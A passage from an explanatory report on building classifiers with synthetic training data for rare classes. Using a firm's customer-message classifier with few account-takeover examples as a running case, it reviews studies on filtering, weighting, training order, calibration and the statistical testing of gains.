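Accuracy tripled on the rarest species and rose slightly on the common ones. On Flower-LT, a similar set of flower photographs, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 83.5% on the rarest classes and stayed at 99.5% on the most common. BOB has no selection step, so these gains came entirely from the added images. Part of the gain over real data alone probably came from balancing the classes, which repeating real photographs might also have achieved. BOB's lead of nearly 14 points over DataDream is better evidence for its way of generating images, because both methods added a similar number.

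In a further experiment, on aircraft with ten photographs per class, borrowing backgrounds and poses from other classes improved accuracy. Accuracy was 73.8% when they came from the whole dataset and 64.4% when they came only from the same class. It was 72.1% when GPT invented them.

The firm could try the same idea with text by having the generator write takeover messages that copy the length, tone and spelling of its 294 other real messages. This would add variety that six messages can't provide and make the synthetic takeovers harder to recognise by their style. It would not add new kinds of takeover, and the firm would have to keep details such as late fees from carrying over with the style.

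### What a filter does to rare classes

Jiang, Subedar and Tickoo (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification*, report results with and without a filter for the synthetic images. They used 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes and generated enough images to bring each class up to the size of the largest. For dermatofibroma, a rare benign growth, this meant about 50 synthetic images for each real one. The filter then removed images that an anomaly detector flagged as unlike the real ones in their class. For the two largest and three smallest classes, the table shows the share of each class that the classifier identified correctly, averaged over five splits of the data.

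| Class | Real images | Real data only | All synthetic images added | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | 12,875 | 75.3% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Melanoma | 4,522 | 69.4% | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 628 | 56.1% | 77.2% | 74.5% |
| Vascular lesions | 253 | 87.6% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| Dermatofibroma | 239 | 61.1% | 89.7% | 88.0% |

Adding unfiltered generated images raised average accuracy over the eight classes from 67.7% to 80.0%, and filtering them raised it only slightly further, to 80.2%. The filter improved accuracy on the most common class by 3 points but lowered it on the three rarest by 0.4 to 2.7 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that noisy images mostly harm common classes, which already have enough clean ones, while for rare classes the benefit of extra images can outweigh the harm from more noise.

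The filter raised the overall F1 score from 0.760 to 0.780, so it probably reduced false alarms. The firm should therefore be wary of using one cutoff for all classes. It could filter synthetic billing messages more strictly than synthetic takeover messages.

### Sampling new points instead of new texts

A cheaper approach adds new embeddings without writing any text or drawing any images. In *Efficient Long-Tail Learning in Latent Space by sampling Synthetic Data* (Sharma, 2025), a fixed image model converts each picture to an embedding. The method then samples new points around the real ones until every class is as large as the largest, and trains a simple linear classifier on all of them. Around each real embedding μ, the probability of a new point z is proportional to

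exp(κ·(μ · z))

Both have length 1, so the inner product measures how similar they are. A larger κ keeps the new points closer to the real one. The method sets κ separately for each real embedding, using a larger κ when the nearest neighbour in the same class is closer.

Sharma compared this method with simpler ones on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

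| Method | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No added points | 90.7% | 84.1% |
| Repeated real points | 91.2% | 87.3% |
| Points between real ones (SMOTE) | 91.4% | 88.7% |
| Sampled points | 91.4% | 89.1% |

At a ratio of 100, repeating real points accounts for about two-thirds of the gain from sampling, so most of the improvement came from balancing the classes. The method adds every point it samples, without a selection step. On Places-LT, a set of photographs of places, accuracy was 49.3% for common classes and 47.0% for rare ones. Sharma gives no results without synthetic points, so it is unclear how much accuracy the common classes lost.

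The firm could apply this to message embeddings at almost no cost. But the new points would all cluster tightly around its six takeover messages, so they might add little to the effective sample size, however many the firm generated. Staff also couldn't read the new points to check their labels.

In another comparison, generated examples clearly beat repeated ones when real data were scarce, but not when they were plentiful. *Time-Domain Synthesis of Gravitational-Wave Detector Glitches using Class-Conditional Derivative Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) enlarged each class of detector signals to 5,000 examples, either by repeating real signals or by adding generated ones. With 194 to 349 real signals per class, accuracy was 92.2% with repetition and 92.4% with generation. With 28 to 50, repetition gave 86.9% and generation 90.6%, but the real signals alone gave 90.5%. With 8 to 15,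 repetition gave 87.4%, generation 91.0% and the real signals alone 85.7%. However, classifiers trained only on 5,000 generated signals per class reached 91% to 92% however small the real training set was. The generator may therefore have learned from more real signals than that set contained, which would make the comparison too favourable to generation.

### Targeting the examples a classifier finds hard

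Image difficulty, as well as class size, can guide where to add synthetic data. In each round, *GenDataAgent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) picks the real training images whose correct labels get the lowest probabilities from the classifier. Llama-2 makes small changes to these images' captions, and Stable Diffusion generates new images from the edited captions. A filter then drops the generated images whose gradients change least during training, which Li, Chen and colleagues treat as a sign that the images don't fit the real data.

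They added these steps one at a time on six image datasets. On average, untargeted synthetic images raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Targeting hard examples added another 0.5 points, varying the captions 0.3 and filtering 0.35. Choosing what to generate and what to keep therefore added 1.15 points in total, more than the untargeted images did.

The datasets were not long-tailed, but the results include the ratio of the worst class's accuracy to the best class's. For 200 bird species, this ratio was 0.13 with real data. Untargeted synthetic images left average accuracy unchanged at 83.1% but reduced the ratio to zero, which means the classifier got every test image of at least one species wrong. With targeting, the ratio rose to 0.25 and average accuracy to 83.6%. The ratio was the same in three repeated runs of the full method, but it depends on only two classes and doesn't show how much accuracy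 the easier classes gained or lost.

Targeting also made it safer to use more synthetic data. Accuracy fell to 78.4% with ten untargeted synthetic images for each real bird photograph. The full method reached 84.5%. It generated the same total over 20 rounds, but trained on half as many synthetic images as real ones at a time.

A classifier can memorise the firm's six takeover messages, so the firm should use cross-validation to find the hard ones. If the classifier misses the message about an unordered parcel, the firm can check that the label is right and then ask for more messages about unfamiliar deliveries. A mislabelled message also gets a low probability, so skipping the check could produce many copies of the same mistake.

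## Combining selected examples with real data and testing whether selection helped

The firm now has its selected synthetic messages and 300 real ones. If it pools the two, the synthetic messages can dominate training because there are so many of them. It can prevent this by giving the synthetic data a separate weight, or by training on the two sources one after the other. It then has to test whether the selected messages did better than the alternatives, which is difficult with so few real messages to test on.

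### A separate weight for synthetic data

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, study training that minimises

(1 − α)·(average loss on real data) + α·(average loss on surrogate data)

Surrogate data can be synthetic, or real data from a different source. The weight α sets the surrogate data's share of the total loss. Pooling n real and m synthetic examples is the special case α = m/(n + m).

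They illustrate the effect with a simple problem, estimating the average of d features. If each feature has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is

α²·(G + d/m) + (1 − α)²·d/n

where G is the squared distance between the true real and synthetic averages. More synthetic data shrink d/m but leave G unchanged. The best weight is

α* = (d/n)/(G + d/m + d/n)

The table uses invented values, with 30 features, 1,000 synthetic messages and G = 0.2.

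| Real messages | Error, real only | Error, pooled | Best α | Error, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.00 | 0.23 | 96% | 0.22 |
| 180 | 0.167 | 0.169 | 42% | 0.097 |
| 1,800 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 7% | 0.016 |

With six real messages, pooling works almost as well as the best weight. With 180, pooling doesn't reduce the error, while the best weight cuts it by 42%. With 1,800, pooling doubles the error. The firm may therefore want a higher synthetic weight for takeovers than for billing. But the gap is probably wider for takeovers, and if G were 5 for that class, the best α would fall from 96% to 50%.

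In this problem, using the best weight always beats using real data alone, however different the synthetic data are. Jain and colleagues relate this to Stein's paradox, the statistical result that pulling a noisy average towards an arbitrary point by the right amount reduces its expected error. When G is very large, however, both the right amount and the benefit are close to zero.

For other models, they propose a scaling law for the excess error, which is the error above the lowest achievable level:

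α²·S(∞) + [α²·(S(m) − S(∞))^(1/β) + (1 − α)²·R(n)^(1/β)]^β

R(n) is the excess error after training on n real examples alone, S(m) is the excess error on real data after training on m surrogate examples alone, and S(∞) is the limit of S(m) as m grows. The exponent β comes from the learning curve for real data. With β = 1, the law gives the formula for the simple problem above. A developer can fit the two learning curves separately, then predict the best α without training on every mixture.

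The law predicted the results of most of their experiments well. In one, IMDb film reviews were the real data and reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or the book site Goodreads were the surrogates. Weighted training on both sources beat training on either alone, while adding surrogate reviews without weighting could make results worse. But people wrote all of these reviews, and the researchers had 10,000 IMDb reviews for validation. The firm's learning curves would be much noisier, so it should instead try a few values of α, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and compare them on real messages held out of training.

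Published weights vary too much to provide a default. *Task-Conditioned Synthetic Data Generation for Improving Machine Learning Performance* (2026), on agricultural prediction, gives each synthetic example a base weight of 0.3. *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025), on images, gives the real and synthetic losses equal weight, although it uses five synthetic images for each real one. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a best weight of about 0.62 for real data. That result applies to models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output, with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. The effect of weighting can also fade as a network memorises its training data, so the best weight may depend on how long training lasts.

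In a later theoretical paper, *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) predict that test error first falls and then rises as the synthetic share grows. They confirmed this pattern on small photographs and brain scans. In their regression model, the best number of synthetic examples grows more slowly than the number of real ones, increasing only about sixfold when the number of real examples increases tenfold. The closer the generator is to the real data, the more synthetic examples are worth adding.

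### Synthetic first or real first

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) compares training on a mixture of synthetic and real data with training on synthetic data first and real data last. It assumes that synthetic and real inputs have the same distribution but their labels follow different rules. If a fixed share p of the mixture is synthetic, the excess error levels off at around p² times the squared difference between the rules, however much data the model trains on. Training on real data last avoids this floor.

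Suppose a model has one coefficient, whose correct value is 10 on real data and 8 on synthetic data. Training on an equal mixture brings the coefficient to 9. If the model trains on synthetic data first, the coefficient reaches 8 and then moves towards 10 during the real stage. If each pass over the real data halves the remaining distance, the coefficient is 0.25 away from 10 after three passes, compared with 1.25 if it had started from zero. But if the synthetic value were −5, it would end up about 1.9 away, so the synthetic stage would have done harm.

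This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' result that the best weight α shrinks towards zero as real data accumulate. Choosing α well therefore also avoids the floor that remains with a fixed weight.

FewGen, an early method for text, uses the opposite order. Meng, Michalski and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Language Models as Training Data Generators for Augmentation-Enhanced Few-Shot Learning*, fine-tuned a generator on 16 real examples per class. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on those examples first, then on the generated ones, with three protections against wrong labels:

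- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the given label with a slightly lower one. With four classes and a smoothing weight of 0.1, the given label gets 92.5% and each of the others 2.5%.
- Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the classifier's predictions for each text and penalises new predictions that depart from it. This makes it harder for the classifier to memorise a wrong label suddenly, or to forget what it learned from the real examples.
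- A filter uses only the texts whose average prediction strongly agrees with their label.

The table shows results on real test data for four tasks that compare pairs of texts. The figures are accuracy, except for QQP, which uses F1.

| Training | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples only | 68.3 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| FewGen | 75.7 | 71.5 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
| Without label smoothing | 75.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
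| Without temporal ensembling | 72.2 | 65.8 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Real and synthetic pooled | 68.9 | 64.3 | 71.1 | 59.6 |

Temporal ensembling made a bigger difference than label smoothing. On three of the four tasks, pooling the real and synthetic data lost all or nearly all of the gain over using real examples alone, or gave worse results than real examples alone. But the pooled run repeated each real example 100 times to balance the two sources, so the classifier may have memorised them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training on real data first is better.

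The two training orders use real data for different purposes. In FewGen, the classifier trains on real examples first so that it can detect doubtful synthetic labels. In Li and Zou's model, the real examples come second and correct errors learned from the synthetic data, which requires more real examples. The firm has plenty of real billing messages for that correction but only six real takeover examples, so it should compare both orders against a weighted mixture of real and synthetic data.

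### Whether the probabilities are right

The firm's rule for flagging takeovers compares the cost of a miss with the cost of a false alarm, so it needs accurate probabilities as well as accurate labels. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence in each bin, weighted by bin size. Suppose a classifier makes 200 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 63% are right. The differences are 15 and 3 points, so the ECE is 11 points.

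Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024), in *Fill In The Gaps*, used synthetic texts to reduce this error. They trained BERT on real data and found the bins where its confidence differed from the observed frequency by more than three points. For each text in these bins, they gave Llama 2 the probability BERT had assigned and asked for similar texts with a probability adjusted to close the difference. They then used Llama 2 to check the labels and retrained BERT with the new texts.

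The table shows their results with 20 bins, averaged over three runs. Temperature scaling, the standard alternative, divides the classifier's raw scores by a number fitted on validation data and needs no synthetic texts.

| Task (two classes each) | Real training texts | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints in tweets | 3,104 | 86.7% → 89.0% | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
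| Subjective or objective | 8,000 | 95.5% → 95.9% | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Banking requests | 177 | 70.8% → 95.0% | 23.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Product reviews | 3,012 | 88.4% → 89.6% | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Subjects of papers | 4,800 | 80.5% → 82.0% | 10.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Diagnoses | 2,662 | 86.4% → 86.7% | 5.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

Synthetic texts improved calibration on all six tasks, but temperature scaling did as well or better on three. The synthetic texts had the advantage of also raising accuracy. The retrained classifier, unlike the first, also seems to have been trained on the validation texts, so some of the improvement may come from extra real data.

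The paper's headline accuracy increase of up to 34% is the relative gain on banking requests, a task with only 80 test examples. Isotonic regression, which rescales the probabilities without reversing their order, raised accuracy on that task to 85.0% and cut the ECE to 6.3. A better cutoff could therefore account for more than half of the accuracy gain. A firm that mainly needs better probabilities should try rescaling them first.

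### The comparisons a claim needs

The final classifier has to be tested on real messages. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a flexible classifier trained only on synthetic data can fail on real data even when the Wasserstein distance between the two is arbitrarily small, so no distance can replace this test. Five comparisons each measure a different aspect of the result.

| Compare the final classifier with | A lead suggests that |
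|---|---|
| Real messages only | Adding synthetic messages helps |
| Real messages plus the full pool | Dropping some of the pool helps |
| Real messages plus a random subset of the same size | The selection rule beats chance |
| More real labels for the same money | The synthetic messages are worth their cost |
| The generator labelling messages itself | Training a classifier is worthwhile |

The second and third comparisons can give different results. SynAlign's weighted sample beat a random subset by up to 1.8 points but the full pool by less than 0.4. A selected set can also beat a bad pool just because it is smaller. In FROST's advert test, dropping 70% of the synthetic data at random removed most of the harm. *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility* (2025) shows how to run the random control on medical images. It trained two kinds of network on high-scoring synthetic images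 and on an equally large random sample from the whole pool, then repeated the comparison with 80% and 60% of each set.

The firm should draw several random subsets, since one may be unusually good or bad. Each should have the same class shares as the selected set, or the comparison will also measure the effect of class balance. Every classifier should train for the same number of updates, as in *Does Feasibility Matter?*, and have the same opportunity for tuning. For the fourth comparison, if generating and checking the pool costs $200 and a label costs 50 cents, the firm could instead label 400 more real examples, which would include about eight takeovers.

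Random choice is also the right control for methods of choosing the examples in a prompt. *Use Random Selection for Now* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods with random choice and with using no examples. The researchers took 20 real texts per class from eight datasets and had three open models paraphrase them or write new ones. The datasets, models and three random draws of real texts gave 72 cases. The researchers trained RoBERTa classifiers on the real and generated texts, then tested each one on familiar data, from the same dataset, and on shifted data, usually from another dataset for the same task. For example, they tested a classifier trained on tweets on restaurant and business reviews.

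| Way of choosing examples | Best on familiar data | Best on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16 | 3 |
| No examples | 2 | 7 |
| Easy and ambiguous texts | 11 | 8 |
| Dissimilar synthetic texts | 10 | 23 |
| Six other rules combined | 33 | 31 |

(The paper gives random choice a total of 8 on shifted data, but the entries for the individual datasets add up to 3.)

At least one of the eight rules beat both random choice and no examples in 54 of the 72 familiar cases. If all ten options were equally good, this would happen by luck in about 58 cases. No single rule came first on familiar data as often as random choice did.

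On shifted data, though, one rule came first in 23 cases, about three times as many as expected by chance. Under this rule, the generator writes a set of texts, and the ones least like each other are then used as prompt examples. Its lead over the better of random choice and no examples was statistically significant in only six cases, and the gains averaged over models and draws were small or absent on most datasets. The firm can therefore choose its prompt examples at random and try this rule only if it expects its messages to change, for example when it opens a new support channel.

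### Retrieved real data

For the fourth comparison, the firm can search for existing real examples. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, compared such examples with images from Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on a public collection of two billion captioned images. For five recognition tasks, they generated images of each class and retrieved real ones from that collection by matching captions or comparing embeddings. They filtered both sets the same way, removed retrieved images that matched the test data, and fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, separately on each set.

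Retrieved images matched or beat the same number of synthetic images on every task. On the aircraft model task, where synthetic images helped most, 139,000 of them raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 synthetic images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding synthetic images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

To find out why retrieved real images trained better classifiers than synthetic ones, Geng and colleagues passed the real images partway through the generator, which added its visual flaws but kept the content. On aircraft, even slight changes reduced accuracy, so the flaws explain part of the difference. But heavily altered real images still trained a better classifier than fully synthetic ones, which often showed the wrong number of engines or wheels, so wrong content explains part of it too.

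Synthetic images can do better when they show something the available real images don't. *SynGallery* (2026), a study of recognizing individual paintings, replaced 12,403 studio photographs with as many synthetic views of the paintings hanging in galleries, and the main recognition score rose from 67.2 to 73.5. The synthetic views were made from the catalogue photographs but show each painting from several angles. The study didn't compare them with retrieved photographs of paintings in galleries.

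Most firms can't search the data a commercial language model was trained on, but they can search their own unlabelled customer messages. Real takeover messages found there should be one of the baselines the synthetic messages must outperform.

### Splitting 300 real messages

Test messages can leak into the training data through prompts. They can also bias selection, because a rule that compares candidates with the test messages will favour texts that resemble them. Tuning on the test messages also exaggerates accuracy. Suppose the firm tests 20 settings on the same 60 messages, and each setting's true accuracy is 80%. If the settings' errors were independent, the highest score would be almost 90% by luck. Their errors overlap, which makes the exaggeration smaller but doesn't remove it.

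The firm can keep these uses apart by adding a separate reference set to its five-part cross-validation:

1. Divide the 300 messages into five parts of 60, with similar class shares. Keep messages from the same customer together.
2. Set one part aside as the test set.
3. Use a second part as the real reference set, for scoring candidates and choosing α and other settings.
4. Use the other 180 messages as prompt examples and as real training data.
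5. Generate a new pool, select from it, train the classifier and label the test set.
6. Repeat with each part as the test set, then combine the 300 predictions.

The firm has to generate five pools, because a classifier trained on a pool can't be fairly tested on the messages used to prompt that pool. Afterwards, the firm can run the same procedure on all 300 messages to build its final classifier.

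Each test set and each reference set still contains only one or two takeovers. The firm may also read the results, rewrite its prompt and run everything again, which gradually tunes the prompt to the test messages. A final test, run only once on newly labelled messages, avoids that.

### How small a gain a test can detect

If a classifier labels 80% of 500 test messages correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

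√(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 1.8 percentage points

so the 95% confidence interval is about 3.5 points either way. If two classifiers were tested on separate sets of 500, the difference between them would have a standard error of 2.5 points. A gain of 0.4 points, typical of many selection methods, would be invisible.

Testing both classifiers on the same messages is more precise, because only the messages that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose there are 50 of these, and the new classifier is right on 26 and the old one on 24. The gain of 0.4 points is a difference of two messages, and its standard error is 1.4 points. If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 89% of the time. With the same rate of disagreement, the firm would need about 50,000 test messages for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points. With its 300,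 it could reliably detect only gains of about five points or more.

Results also vary with the random seed used in training. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 0.6 points. Reducing that to 0.2 takes 50 runs of each classifier. More runs can't make up for a small test set, because every run is scored on the same test messages. For measures that weight classes equally, most of the uncertainty comes from the rarest class. Finding one more of the six takeovers raises average recall over the four classes by 4.2 points.

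When labelling is expensive, the firm can test as it labels and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests for engineering data. For each new real example, the tests subtract the loss of the model trained with synthetic data from the loss of the model trained without them. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the average difference is positive. If synthetic data don't help, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The firm can therefore check the total after every message and conclude that the synthetic data help if it reaches $20.

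Their faster version needs fewer real examples, but it assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when the synthetic data are useless. In a classification task and two wireless-network tasks, it needed far fewer test examples than the basic version to detect useful synthetic data, and it kept false positives below the target.

The symmetry assumption is risky for rare classes. Suppose synthetic data lower the loss by 0.02 on 98% of messages and raise it by 0.98 on the 2% that are takeovers. The average change is zero, but the differences aren't symmetric, so a positive result from the faster test wouldn't show that the loss fell on average. Both versions of the test also compare two particular trained models, so the firm would still have to repeat the training with other seeds.
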